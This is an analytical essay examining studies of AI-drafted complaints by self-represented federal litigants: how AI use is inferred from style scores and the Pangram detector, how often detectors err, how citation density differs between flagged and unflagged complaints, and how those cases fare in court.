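Complaint A reads like an ordinary complaint with several claims, and Complaint B like a brief. The standard density can't tell them apart.

Counting each authority only once would show how many different sources a plaintiff relied on. It would also avoid most of the trouble with short forms, since "Id." would add nothing to the total. Eyecite's grouping function makes this fairly easy, but it can link a reference to the wrong case, especially if OCR has garbled the full citation before it.

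A count of case citations alone would be the best sign that someone has treated a complaint as a brief. Liu and colleagues reported the number of cases per document, which is useful for estimating how much checking a document requires, because a judge or opposing lawyer has to check every case however long the document is.

Citations per page are easy to count by hand and don't require an accurate word count, which helps when a scan is poor. But page counts vary with font size, spacing and handwriting, so a double-spaced complaint would have about half as many citations per page as the same text in single spacing.

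Counting citations per claim would help most in testing the rival explanation that AI users bring cases involving more statutes. Complaint A has many citations, but it also has four claims to support. Claims are hard to count, though. Some courts' templates, such as the Northern District of California's, give each claim its own section, but in a complaint written without a template, one paragraph may contain three claims or none. A person would have to read each complaint, or check a language model's reading of it, and readers would sometimes disagree. This would still be manageable for a sample of a few hundred complaints.

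## How AI drafting is inferred from a complaint's text

A citation count doesn't show whether a person or a chatbot wrote a complaint. Neither Cohen-Sasson nor Shah and Levy observed anyone using AI, so both studies inferred its use from the complaints' wording. Cohen-Sasson built a score from three features of style, while Shah and Levy ran complaints through a commercial AI detector. The two methods produce different errors, and the studies applied them to different groups of plaintiffs.

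### Three features of style

Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints that self-represented plaintiffs filed in fiscal years 2018 to 2025. All came from civil rights or "other statutory" cases, the two categories where self-representation had grown most.

Language models tend to write sentences of similar length, so a low standard deviation (a measure of spread) in sentence length counts as evidence of AI drafting. So does a high density of marker words such as "delve," which appear far more often in AI prose than in human prose. The studies that Cohen-Sasson cites on marker words examined scientific papers, and the same words may not indicate AI drafting in a legal complaint.

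The score also uses lexical diversity, the variety of words in a text. The simplest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total. "The officer searched the car and the officer searched the bag" has 6 different words out of 11, a ratio of 0.55. This ratio falls as a text gets longer and common words recur, so a 20-page complaint would look less varied than a two-page one by the same writer. The moving-average version avoids this by calculating the ratio for words 1 to 50, then 2 to 51, and so on, and averaging the results. Cohen-Sasson expected AI-written text to have a higher average.

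He turned each measurement into a rank, with higher ranks for more AI-like text, and flagged complaints with a combined score above 2.25. The paper calls the score an average of the three ranks, but also says that 2.25 is equivalent to an average rank at the 75th percentile. The score is almost certainly a sum, because if ranks run from 0 to 1, their average can't exceed 1, whereas three ranks of 0.75 add up to 2.25.

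A complaint can exceed the cutoff without looking AI-like on every measure. For example, ranks of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.45 add up to 2.30, even though the last is slightly below the midpoint.

### Subtracting the baseline

Some people wrote this way before chatbots existed, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of complaints above the cutoff before ChatGPT's release from the share above it afterward. The net share was 13.9% for non-form complaints, 4.3% for form complaints and 9.8% for the two combined.

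The subtraction corrects the total but doesn't show which flagged complaints belong to the baseline. Cohen-Sasson reports the net shares but not the baseline, which can be roughly estimated in two ways. If the three ranks were unrelated and evenly spread from 0 to 1, about 7% of non-form complaints from before ChatGPT would exceed the 2.25 cutoff (0.75³ ÷ 6). Adding the net 13.9% gives a total of about 21% after the release, a third of it baseline. The second estimate uses the 2,317 non-form cases that were filed after the release and had already ended. The score flagged 406 of them, or 17.5%, which implies a baseline of 3.6%, or about a fifth of the flagged complaints. On either estimate, a substantial minority of flagged complaints would probably have exceeded the cutoff without any AI.

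The method also assumes that human writing stayed the same, but people who began suing after 2022 may write differently from earlier plaintiffs. Form complaints provide a partial check because AI text should be less common in them. If their 4.3-point rise had nothing to do with AI, and free drafting would have changed by the same amount without AI, then AI would account for only 9.6 of the 13.9 points. That estimate is probably too low, since some form complaints contain AI text.

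### Four checks on the score

The most persuasive of Cohen-Sasson's four checks tests whether the three features occur together. He counted the complaints that passed the 75th-percentile mark on all three measures. If the measures were unrelated, about 1.6% would do so (a quarter of a quarter of a quarter). Before ChatGPT, 2.08% did, or 1.33 times the chance rate. Afterwards, 8.31% did. Each feature had also become more common on its own, which raised the chance rate to about 3.2%, but the actual figure was 2.60 times that. The features increasingly appeared in the same documents, which suggests a common source. Chatbots are the obvious candidate, though a widely copied sample complaint could have a similar effect.

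Raising the cutoff made the result smaller but didn't change its direction. The net share of non-form complaints was 15.4% at a cutoff of 2.00 and 10.3% at 2.50.

The other two checks are weaker. In non-form complaints, sentence-length variation fell by 5.8%, marker words rose by 5.8% and lexical diversity rose by 1.0%. All three changes went in the expected direction, but the score is calculated from these features, so a rise in the score almost guarantees some changes like these.

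The quarterly flagging rate also rose in step with ChatGPT's weekly users and with Google searches for "AI". The rank correlations were 0.936 and 0.944, where 1 means that the quarters fall in the same order in both series. But the comparison covers only 11 or 12 quarters, and almost anything that grew steadily over those three years would correlate just as well.

None of these checks used complaints known to be AI-written, so the share of AI-written complaints that score above 2.25 is unknown. A researcher could estimate it by having chatbots draft several hundred complaints from real facts and scoring them.

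### A detector applied to 1,600 complaints

Shah and Levy used Pangram, a neural network trained to distinguish human from AI writing. Its maker, Pangram Labs, gave them access. Emi and Spero (2024), of Pangram Labs, report that they trained it partly on human texts it had misclassified and on AI-generated counterparts to those texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes how Pangram splits a document into segments and scores each one before giving an overall result.

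Shah and Levy randomly selected 200 complaints per year from 2019 to 2026. They removed the PACER headers and counted a complaint as a hit whenever Pangram gave a nonzero probability that AI had generated the text.

| Year filed | Complaints | Hits | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 800 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0–0.7% |
| 2023 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.3–3.6% |
| 2024 | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 1.7–7.0% |
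| 2025 | 200 | 21 | 10.5% | 7.0–15.5% |
| Early 2026 | 200 | 36 | 18.0% | 13.3–23.9% |

The intervals show the uncertainty from sampling only 200 complaints a year. The upward trend is clear, but the 2026 figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%.

These percentages cover complaints by both lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs, which Shah and Levy sampled from the RECAP archive, where people without lawyers are underrepresented. A critique from Georgetown Law mistakenly inserts "in SRL federal filings" into its quotation of the result (SRL stands for self-represented litigant), and eDiscovery Today's *A Spike in Pro Se Filings Is Not Leading to Success* (2026) also presents the figures as evidence about *pro se* filings. The study doesn't measure the rate for self-represented plaintiffs separately, but it is higher than 18% if they use AI more than lawyers do.

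Cohen-Sasson's results fit that possibility. From 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 30 of Shah and Levy's 600 complaints, or 5%. Over nearly the same period, Cohen-Sasson's net share for self-represented plaintiffs was 9.8%, counting form and non-form complaints together. But the difference in methods could also explain the gap.

### How often detectors are wrong

A detector can flag human writing (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative). False positives are easier to measure in older documents. Wheeler (2026) points out in *pangram is good* that anything the detector flags in writing from before 2022 is a false positive, because no comparable AI writing tools were in use then.

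Pangram does very well on this test. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the evaluation that Shah and Levy relied on, compared four detectors and found that only Pangram kept false positives to 0.5% or less without sacrificing accuracy. More recently, Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 version on 495 passages from before 2022 and found no false positives. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, report none among 9,687 human documents. One of that paper's co-authors works at Pangram Labs, but Epoch AI's result is consistent with theirs.

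These tests provide little evidence about complaints, however, because none of them included court filings. Jabarian and Imas used blogs, reviews, news articles, novels and résumés, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where they work.

Some evidence on false positives comes from formal and legal prose. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026), which Pangram partly funded, ran Pangram on 864 official documents from 2021, including *Federal Register* entries, and found almost no AI signal. Julian Nyarko found some AI signal in 9 of 273 articles published in top law reviews in 2025, according to Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used* (2026). Even if all nine were false positives, the error rate would be only 3.3%.

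In the most relevant test, Shah and Levy's, Pangram flagged one of 800 complaints from before 2023 as AI-written. But if lawyers wrote most of those complaints, the test mainly measures Pangram's false positive rate on lawyers' prose. Running Pangram on Cohen-Sasson's 7,000-plus complaints from before ChatGPT would give a much better estimate of that rate for people without lawyers.

Detectors may also mistake the English of non-native speakers for AI prose, as earlier research found. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) checked for this in 7,462 applications to an American master's program and found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. But applicants to a competitive graduate program aren't typical of immigrants who sue without a lawyer.

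Isley and colleagues also found that false-positive rates depend on which verdicts count as AI-written. Pangram's rate was much higher when they included documents labeled "mixed". That change alone made little difference for GPTZero, a rival detector, but its rate rose about tenfold when they also accepted its less confident verdicts. Shah and Levy's rule is similarly lenient because it counts any probability above zero, although it produced few false positives in their older complaints. Stray text can also affect the label. When Isley and colleagues removed headers and essay questions from the files, 865 essays went from an AI label to a non-AI one. A court template's printed instructions might have a similar effect.

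In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all 297 passages that AI models wrote from a basic prompt. It missed 10% when the models imitated a particular author from five samples, and 25% of the imitations of scientific writing. Software that disguises AI text evades detection far more often. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written abstracts of academic papers through one such program, and Pangram and GPTZero then flagged fewer than 4% of them. Plaintiffs probably have less reason than students to use such software, but nobody has checked.

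### Editing, translation and research

Many plaintiffs may use AI without having it write the whole complaint, for example by asking a chatbot to improve the English in their own first draft. Karr and colleagues simulated this by having Google's Gemini reword published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the reworded abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. It had flagged none of the 2013 to 2015 abstracts before they were reworded. Desai and colleagues explain that Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain threshold, so it may not flag very light edits. The lightest edits in one of their datasets changed about 2% of the words.

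Cohen-Sasson's score is probably less sensitive to editing, because a few reworded paragraphs may barely change the style of a long complaint. He describes the score as conservative about light editing, translation, brainstorming and legal research. Translation is especially hard to classify because a complaint that a plaintiff wrote in Spanish and a chatbot translated contains the plaintiff's facts and arguments in the model's English. Neither study tested its method on such complaints.

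This affects what we can infer about citations from a flag. A plaintiff who asks a chatbot only to polish a draft may get flagged even though every citation was the plaintiff's own. Another plaintiff might ask a chatbot for relevant cases and cite them in a complaint written without its help. Neither method would be likely to flag that complaint, even if the chatbot had supplied every citation. Citations can also affect the style measures, for example by breaking up sentences, which complicates any comparison of citation density.

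Desai and colleagues distinguished who supplied a text's ideas from who wrote its prose. When people had supplied the ideas and AI the wording, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as human 99% of the time and the prose as AI 81% of the time. Their documents included essays, news and fiction, but the approach might suit complaints, where the plaintiff has to supply the facts. Citations would still need a separate test, since either a person or the AI could have supplied them.

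The two methods are also likely to misjudge different people. Cohen-Sasson's score could flag a retired teacher with an even style and a large vocabulary, or someone who copied a lawyer's complaint from the internet. Pangram seems less likely to make those mistakes, but it is harder to say why it flags a particular text. Karr and colleagues found that its scores tended to rise with the proportion of long words and academic vocabulary. In their sample of unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, it flagged 27% of those in theology and 2% of those in chemistry. Some of those scholars may have used AI, so the difference doesn't prove that Pangram made errors.

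### From flags to actual AI use

The share of complaints that a method flags isn't the share that AI helped write. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, treat this as a measurement problem and correct for both kinds of error. Their statistical model is elaborate, but the basic correction is simple:

actual share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

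The actual share of AI-written complaints depends on the detection rate, which is the share of AI-written documents that the method catches. Pangram flagged 18.0% of the complaints in Shah and Levy's 2026 sample, with a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. If it catches 97% of AI-written complaints, the rate Desai and colleagues found for fully AI-written texts, the actual share is 18.5%. If it catches only 75%, as with imitated scientific writing, the actual share is about 24%.

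Cohen-Sasson's estimate applies only part of the same correction. He subtracts the baseline to get the numerator, the net 13.9%, but does not divide by the denominator. With a baseline of 7%, the actual share of AI-written non-form complaints would be about 17% if the score catches nine in ten of them, and about 32% if it catches half.

Running both methods on the same complaints would help narrow that range. Desai and colleagues give Pangram's price as five cents per 100 words, so using it to check 500 complaints of 3,000 words each would cost $750.

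For a single complaint, a hit from Pangram is much stronger evidence than a high score on Cohen-Sasson's measure. Even if Pangram's false-positive rate were 0.7%, the top of the interval for the older complaints, false positives would make up less than 4% of its hits in 2026. For high scores on Cohen-Sasson's measure, the estimated share is between a fifth and a third. But a hit doesn't show whether a chatbot wrote the complaint or only reworded it. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recommends that courts consider the degree and kind of AI involvement and ask about a detector's error rates in the relevant population. Nobody has published those rates for self-represented plaintiffs.

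## How much denser AI-flagged complaints are

Cohen-Sasson found that among complaints drafted freely by plaintiffs without lawyers, those his style score flagged as AI-like had a higher citation density than the rest. Among complaints on court forms, the flagged ones had a lower density. The table gives the median number of citations per 1,000 words.

| Type of complaint | Before ChatGPT (all) | After ChatGPT, unflagged | After ChatGPT, flagged |
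|---|---|---|---|
| Non-form | 3.98 | 4.40 | 6.01 |
| Form | 5.08 | 5.79 | 4.44 |

Among non-form complaints, median citation density is 36.6% higher in AI-flagged complaints than in unflagged ones from the same period. In a 3,000-word complaint, that means about 18 citations instead of 13.

AI-flagged complaints have a citation density of 6.01, which is 51.1% higher than the 3.98 for complaints from before ChatGPT. This comparison is less useful because unflagged complaints also became denser, rising to 4.40, or about a fifth of that increase. Some of their rise could come from AI use that the score missed, in which case the gap between flagged and unflagged complaints understates what AI adds. The rise could also have nothing to do with AI.

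Cohen-Sasson also reports that citation density in non-form complaints rises by 62.2% in civil rights cases and 34.0% in "other statutory" cases. He gives no medians for the two categories and doesn't name the baseline. The word "rises" suggests he compared flagged complaints with those from before ChatGPT. If so, both percentages include any general increase in citations over time.

### Why form complaints show the reverse

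Text pre-printed on court forms could explain much of the reversal. The U.S. Courts' national civil rights template has four full citations even when blank, and some local forms print other statutes. The Central District of California's *Civil Rights Complaint Pursuant to 42 U.S.C. § 1983 (non-prisoners)* (2023) has one citation in its title and opens its first numbered paragraph with the statutes that give the court jurisdiction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida (2020) says its form is for suits under any of three statutes.

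When a plaintiff fills in a template without adding citations, its citation density falls. If the software counts eight citations in a 1,200-word template, the density is 6.7 per 1,000 words. Adding 300 words lowers it to 5.3, and adding 600 instead lowers it to 4.4. Flagged forms could therefore be less dense simply because chatbot users write longer answers.

The style score may add to this effect. A form with three typed sentences is nearly all template, so its score hardly depends on who filled it in. The forms that get flagged probably contain more typed text, which also lowers their citation density.

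The instruction not to cite cases or statutes is a weaker explanation because it applies to everyone who uses the national template. It can explain the gap only if chatbot users obey it more often. They might, if they paste it into the chatbot with the question, but nobody has tested this.

Dilution also can't explain why unflagged forms became denser after ChatGPT, from 5.08 to 5.79. Plaintiffs may have added more citations, courts may have revised their templates, or more of the forms may have come from courts whose templates print more statutes. To find out, a researcher could match each complaint to its blank form, delete the pre-printed text and calculate the density of what the plaintiff typed. If flagged forms were then denser than unflagged ones, the templates would explain the reversal.

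### How much the two groups overlap

A gap between medians doesn't show how often an individual flagged complaint is denser than an unflagged one. Cohen-Sasson reports an effect size, *r*, of 0.170 for that comparison but doesn't define it. It is most likely a rank-biserial correlation, which comes from comparing every flagged complaint with every unflagged one:

*r* = share of pairs in which the flagged complaint is denser − share in which the unflagged one is denser

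A random flagged complaint has a 58.5% chance of being denser in citations than a random unflagged one, if ties are split evenly ((1 + 0.170) ÷ 2). The chance would be 50% if the groups did not differ. It is 61.7% when the comparison is with a random complaint from before ChatGPT (*r* = 0.234). A flagged form has only a 40.6% chance of being denser than an unflagged one (*r* = −0.188).

The p-values support this reading of *r*. Another common effect size, also written *r*, is a test statistic divided by the square root of the sample size. Under that definition, the comparison of flagged forms with pre-ChatGPT forms (*r* = −0.088, p = 0.0203) would imply a total of about 700 complaints. But the sample appears to contain about 3,000 pre-ChatGPT forms alone, judging by its total size and by how the flagging rates for form and non-form complaints combine. Even under the other definition, the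 58.5% would rise only to about 63%.

The p-value for the non-form comparison is below 0.0001, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The gap isn't necessarily large, because with thousands of complaints even a modest difference produces a tiny p-value.

Citation density varies much more within each group than between them. If the densities follow bell curves of equal width on a logarithmic scale, the reported medians and *r* imply that the middle half of unflagged complaints has about 2.2 to 8.8 citations per 1,000 words, and the middle half of flagged complaints has about 3 to 12.

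### The density of a single complaint

Cohen-Sasson's figures allow a rough estimate of how much we can infer from one complaint's citation density about whether it was flagged, though he doesn't calculate this himself. Among finished non-form cases from after ChatGPT's release, 17.5% had flagged complaints, which is the baseline chance that a complaint was flagged, without considering density.

Under the same equal-width model, an *r* of 0.170 means the centers of the two curves are 0.30 standard deviations apart. About 38% of unflagged complaints would then exceed the flagged median of 6.01, compared with half of flagged complaints by definition. The table shows the resulting estimates, with complaint counts rounded.

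| What the reader knows | Flagged | Unflagged | Chance of being flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about density | 406 | 1,911 | 17.5% |
| Density below 4.40 | 155 | 956 | 14% |
| Density above 6.01 | 203 | 728 | 22% |
| Density higher than in 95% of unflagged complaints | 37 | 96 | 28% |

Almost four in five complaints above 6.01 are unflagged. Even at the extreme in the last row, most complaints are unflagged.

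A complaint's chance of being flagged depends more on the share of complaints flagged in its quarter than on its citation density. That share rose from quarter to quarter, so a complaint from late 2025 is more likely to be flagged than an earlier one with the same density. A density above 6.01 multiplies the odds of being flagged by about 1.3, whatever the share. If 40% of complaints were flagged, a density above 6.01 would raise the chance to about 47%. These figures don't measure the chance that AI was used.

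### Do citations help trigger the flag?

The gap between the groups may be partly circular. Cohen-Sasson's score counts uniform sentence lengths and a varied vocabulary as signs of AI, and citations can affect both. He doesn't say whether he removed citations before scoring the complaints.

Case citations can increase the variety of words in a complaint. "Harris v. Mills, 572 F.3d 66, 72 (2d Cir. 2009)" has ten words and numbers, all different. If a 50-word stretch of ordinary prose has 40 different words, replacing ten typical ones with this citation raises the total to about 42. The effect over a whole complaint is much smaller. An extra 1.61 such citations per 1,000 words, the gap between the two groups, would raise average lexical diversity by about 0.4%. That is large enough to matter, since lexical diversity in non-form complaints rose by only 1.0% after ChatGPT's release. Repeating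 "42 U.S.C. § 1983" every few lines would lower lexical diversity.

Abbreviations can also cause errors in software that splits text into sentences, because "v." and "U.S.C." end in periods. Four sentences of 20, 20, 20 and 40 words have a standard deviation of 8.7 words. If the software splits the long one in half at a "v.", the result is five sentences of 20 words with a standard deviation of zero, which looks very much like AI. If it instead cuts "§ 1983" off the end of a 20-word sentence, the standard deviation rises to 12.1, which looks more human. The direction of the net effect depends on the software, which Cohen-Sasson doesn't name.

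The lower density of flagged forms is some evidence that citations don't reliably trigger the flag, although the pre-printed text makes that density hard to interpret. A direct test would replace every citation with the same neutral word, score the complaints again and see which ones remain flagged. If that group still had a median near 6 in the original text, the explanation that citations trigger the flag would fail.

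A second test would use complaints from before ChatGPT. Some of these, probably 150 to 300 non-form complaints, also scored above the cutoff. Cohen-Sasson lists them among his comparison groups but doesn't report their citation density. If they were also about a third denser than their contemporaries, the extra citations would be associated with a writing style that existed before chatbots. If they were no denser, the later gap would be much harder to explain without AI.

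A commercial AI detector would not rely on the three style features, but it might make other errors. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* explains that legal prose has a narrow vocabulary and repeated boilerplate, which give a detector fewer signals to use. In the Stanford team's tests, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings.

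A researcher would therefore have to calibrate the detector on complaints of known origin. The Stanford team built a benchmark called PhantomDocket for this purpose, using filings known to contain AI-fabricated citations and a set of controls. It could be a poor fit for studying citation density, because a filing without citations can't contain a fabricated one, so the AI examples probably cite heavily. Unless the controls do too, a detector tuned on the benchmark could flag complaints as AI-written because they cite heavily. It would be safer for researchers to have chatbots draft complaints from known facts and calibrate the detector on those.

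### Different cases, courts and dates

Civil rights and "other statutory" cases are broad categories, so flagged and unflagged complaints within each may still differ in subject matter. Courts also classify federal civil cases by nature-of-suit code, which Shah and Levy say divides them into about 80 types. Comparing flagged and unflagged complaints with the same code would remove more of the difference in subject matter, but not all of it, because one employment suit can involve a single statute and another can involve four.

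Geography could also matter. Cohen-Sasson flagged 33.3% of non-form complaints in the Tenth Circuit and 30.0% in the Fourth, but only 14.9% in the Ninth and 15.5% in the Sixth. The flagged complaints therefore come disproportionately from some circuits. If self-represented plaintiffs there already cited more law, perhaps because they copied from a local guide or earlier complaints, the flagged median would be higher for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

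The dates of the complaints create a similar problem. Flagging grew more common over the three years, so flagged complaints are on average more recent than unflagged ones, and any general rise in citations would widen the gap. The unflagged median rose by only 0.42 between the two periods, compared with a gap of 1.61, so a general rise probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the unflagged median for late 2025 could be well above 4.40.

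Poverty seems an unlikely explanation. The court had waived the filing fee in 27.3% of the flagged cases and 24.4% of the unflagged ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

Cohen-Sasson could test most of this with his existing data. He matched 97% of the complaints he studied to federal case records, which include the district, filing date and nature-of-suit code. He could therefore compare flagged complaints with unflagged ones from the same district, quarter and type of suit. If the flagged ones were still about a third denser, he would only need to examine differences between individual cases, such as the number of claims.

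### Statutes or court decisions

Cohen-Sasson's published medians combine statutes, regulations and court decisions, so the extra citations could be surplus case law or ordinary good drafting, such as citing the statutes that give the court jurisdiction. Few judges would object if a chatbot added a short paragraph with three jurisdiction and venue statutes to a 2,000-word complaint. That addition would raise the density by about 1.5 citations per 1,000 words, which is nearly the whole gap between flagged and unflagged complaints.

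Five citations to court decisions on the pleading standard would mean something different from five citations to statutes. Separate medians for statutes and case law would distinguish the two. Ideally, the count would also separate statutes that create a claim from those about jurisdiction and venue, which a chatbot may add to any complaint regardless of its subject.

### Complaint length

A complaint can have a higher density because it has more citations or because it has fewer words. Twelve citations give a density of 4.40 in a complaint of about 2,730 words and 6.01 in one of about 2,000. If flagged complaints were typically 27% shorter than the others, the difference in length could explain the whole gap.

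Courts have the opposite impression. In *Mitchel v. Stellantis Financial Services* (2025), which Liu and colleagues quote, a federal court in Virginia observed that AI tools increase self-represented litigants' "ability to draft voluminous pleadings". Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026) reports that judges and legal experts are concerned about the number, length and complexity of AI-generated filings. These are impressions rather than measurements, and judges are more likely to remember long complaints than short ones.

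If flagged complaints are also longer, as the impressions suggest, density understates how many more citations they contain. At the median densities, a 3,000-word flagged complaint has 18 citations, while a 2,000-word unflagged one has about nine. The judge and the other side would have twice as many citations to deal with, although the density is only 36.6% higher.

Cohen-Sasson doesn't report word counts for the two groups. The median length and median number of citations for each would show whether the difference in density comes from citations, length, or both. Comparing complaints of similar length, say 1,000 to 2,000 words, would show whether flagged ones still contain more citations.

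### Real and fabricated citations count the same

Cohen-Sasson doesn't report checking whether the citations were real, or whether the real ones support the points the plaintiffs cited them for.

Fabricated citations could in principle account for the entire gap between the groups. If about 27% of the citations in a typical flagged complaint were fabricated and none in a typical unflagged one, both would have a density of about 4.40 in real citations. The study doesn't show that this happened, but it also can't rule out a smaller share of fabrications, which would still mean that flagged complaints contain less additional law than the medians suggest.

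Shah and Levy plan to examine references to case law and hallucinated citations in later work, so their published results don't show the difference in case citation density either. Running the lookup tools that Hicks describes on a few hundred flagged and unflagged complaints would give a density of real citations for each group. Someone would still have to read the real cases to find out whether they support the plaintiffs' points.

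## How AI-flagged complaints fare in court

AI-flagged non-form complaints had more citations but did not get better results in court. Cohen-Sasson compared non-form cases that were filed after ChatGPT's release and had already ended.

| Outcome | AI-flagged | Unflagged | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% of 406 | 53.6% of 1,911 | 0.006 |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% of 406 | 39.0% of 1,911 | 0.002 |
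| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment for one side | 6.4% of 47 | 8.4% of 333 | 0.635 |

He counted dismissals for want of prosecution (the plaintiff stopped pursuing the case), dismissals for lack of jurisdiction, and a catch-all category called "Other Dismissal", but not settlements or cases that plaintiffs withdrew. The gap of 7.5 percentage points amounts to about 30 extra dismissals among the 406 flagged cases, though given sampling uncertainty it could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 13 points. Most of the gap is in the catch-all category (45.3% against 40.0%), so one can't tell from these figures how many complaints failed for lack of facts.

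The extra dismissals among flagged cases all came before the defendant answered. These early dismissals made up about 37% of all finished flagged cases and 29% of finished unflagged ones, while later dismissals made up about 24% and 25%. Among dismissed cases alone, 60.9% of the flagged ones ended before an answer, compared with 53.9% of the unflagged ones.

There are too few cases to tell whether the two groups' win rates differ. Flagged plaintiffs won 3 of 47 cases and the others won 28 of 333, so one more win would have put the flagged plaintiffs slightly ahead. They would have needed nine wins (19%) for the same statistical test to detect an advantage, which was unlikely because people without lawyers rarely win. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a 2018 University of Chicago study in which self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between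 1998 and 2017.

These are simple comparisons between two groups that also differ in other ways. Flagged complaints came disproportionately from first-time plaintiffs and from certain circuits, and Cohen-Sasson doesn't report adjusting the outcomes for either. If first-time plaintiffs miss more deadlines, for example, courts would dismiss more of their cases whether or not they used AI.

### How unfinished cases distort the result

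In Cohen-Sasson's linked sample, 1,243 of the 5,167 cases from after ChatGPT's release, about a quarter, were still open. Because of this right-censoring, the recent cases that have finished are mostly those that ended quickly, and their outcomes can differ from those of recent cases as a whole.

Shah and Levy illustrate the problem with two hypothetical cases, one dismissed after six months and the other settled after 18. If both began in January 2023, both are over by the end of 2025, and the dismissal rate is 50%. If both began in January 2025, only the dismissed case is over by then, and the dismissal rate appears to be 100%.

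Flagged complaints are more exposed to this distortion because they are more recent on average. Cases that end early are also much more likely to end in dismissal. Cohen-Sasson's percentages imply that 74% of the unflagged cases that ended before an answer were dismissed, compared with 41% of the rest.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Half of all cases end within a year, and courts dismiss 70% of those. The other half take longer, and courts dismiss 40% of them. Flagged and unflagged cases both follow this pattern, but more of the flagged cases are recent, and only the faster half of recent cases have ended. The dismissal rate among recent cases that have ended is therefore 70%, compared with 55% for all cases once they end, so flagged cases appear more likely to be dismissed than they are.

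| | Unflagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints filed | 200 | 200 |
| Older cases, all finished | 120 | 60 |
| Recent cases that have finished | 40 of 80 | 70 of 140 |
| Dismissals among finished cases | 94 of 160 | 82 of 130 |
| Apparent dismissal rate | 59% | 63% |
| Dismissal rate once every case has ended | 55% | 55% |

AI makes no difference in the example, yet a gap of about four points appears, more than half the gap Cohen-Sasson found. The real distortion could be larger or smaller, because he doesn't report how recent each group's cases were. He acknowledges the problem and says that longer observation will allow new estimates.

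### Outcomes over equal periods

Shah and Levy avoided right-censoring by keeping only cases filed at least 180 days before their data ended and counting only what happened in each case's first 180 days, so every case had the same amount of time to finish. However, this window captures only cases that end quickly. A longer one would capture more endings but exclude more of the recent cases, in which AI use is probably most common.

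They found little change in how self-represented cases ended:

| Outcome among cases resolved within 180 days | Before AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

The share of cases that ended within 180 days was also about the same in fiscal years 2023 to 2025 as in 2015 to 2019.

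This is consistent with Cohen-Sasson's result, because Shah and Levy compared all self-represented cases before and after AI, whether or not AI was used to write the complaints. If flagged complaints made up 17.5% of cases, as in his sample, and courts dismissed them 7.5 percentage points more often than the rest, the overall dismissal rate would rise by only 1.3 points. Shah and Levy could easily miss a change that small.

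Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* reads the same figures more favorably, noting that self-represented people now lose less often and settle more often. It leaves out the rise in dismissals, which are also bad for a plaintiff, but dismissals and losses together still fell from about 79% to 76%.

Part of that improvement may come from a change in which parties represent themselves. Shah and Levy include self-represented defendants, and their counts imply that cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from about 19% of the total to 9%. If those defendants lose outright more often than self-represented plaintiffs do, the share of losses would fall even if nobody's prospects improved. Separate figures for plaintiffs would show how much of the improvement remains when defendants are excluded.

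### More activity in each case

Courts have more to process while cases are open, although the cases may be ending at the same pace as before. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, including orders and scheduling notices, in the 54 district courts with full data feeds. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than the average before AI. The increase averaged 64% over the period since late 2022, because most of the growth came in 2025.

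Entries per case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. The rest of the increase came from the number of cases, which must have grown by about 87% per court (2.58 ÷ 1.38 = 1.87). Entries per case rose 48% in the types of case where self-representation was already common, but barely changed in the other types, from 19.0 to 19.2.

Docket entries also rose in cases brought by lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case. Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers are also using AI to draft more, which is plausible, but docket entries don't show who used AI. The number of entries is also a crude measure of work, since a one-line scheduling order and a 100-page motion each count once.

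Georgetown Law objects to describing self-represented litigants as a burden, noting that filings by represented parties also rose by nearly 8% between 2020 and 2025. That is a fair point about blame, but judges and clerks have to handle the additional filings whoever submits them.

Shah and Levy's count doesn't separate AI-written complaints from others. Flagged cases could even have fewer docket entries than average, since more of them end early. Comparing the dockets of Cohen-Sasson's flagged and unflagged cases would show whether they do.

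### Legal polish without facts

Cohen-Sasson proposes three explanations for the worse outcomes. The first is that chatbots make a complaint look more legal without supplying the specific facts that the plausibility test requires.

This would explain why flagged complaints do no better than others, but not why they do worse. If a chatbot adds ten citations to a plaintiff's account without changing it, the judge still has the same facts. The complaint should become weaker only if the chatbot also removes or blurs some of those facts. For example, a plaintiff writing alone might say that her supervisor cut her shifts two days after she reported a broken guardrail. A chatbot might turn this into "Defendant retaliated against Plaintiff for engaging in protected activity", which a judge can set aside as a legal conclusion.

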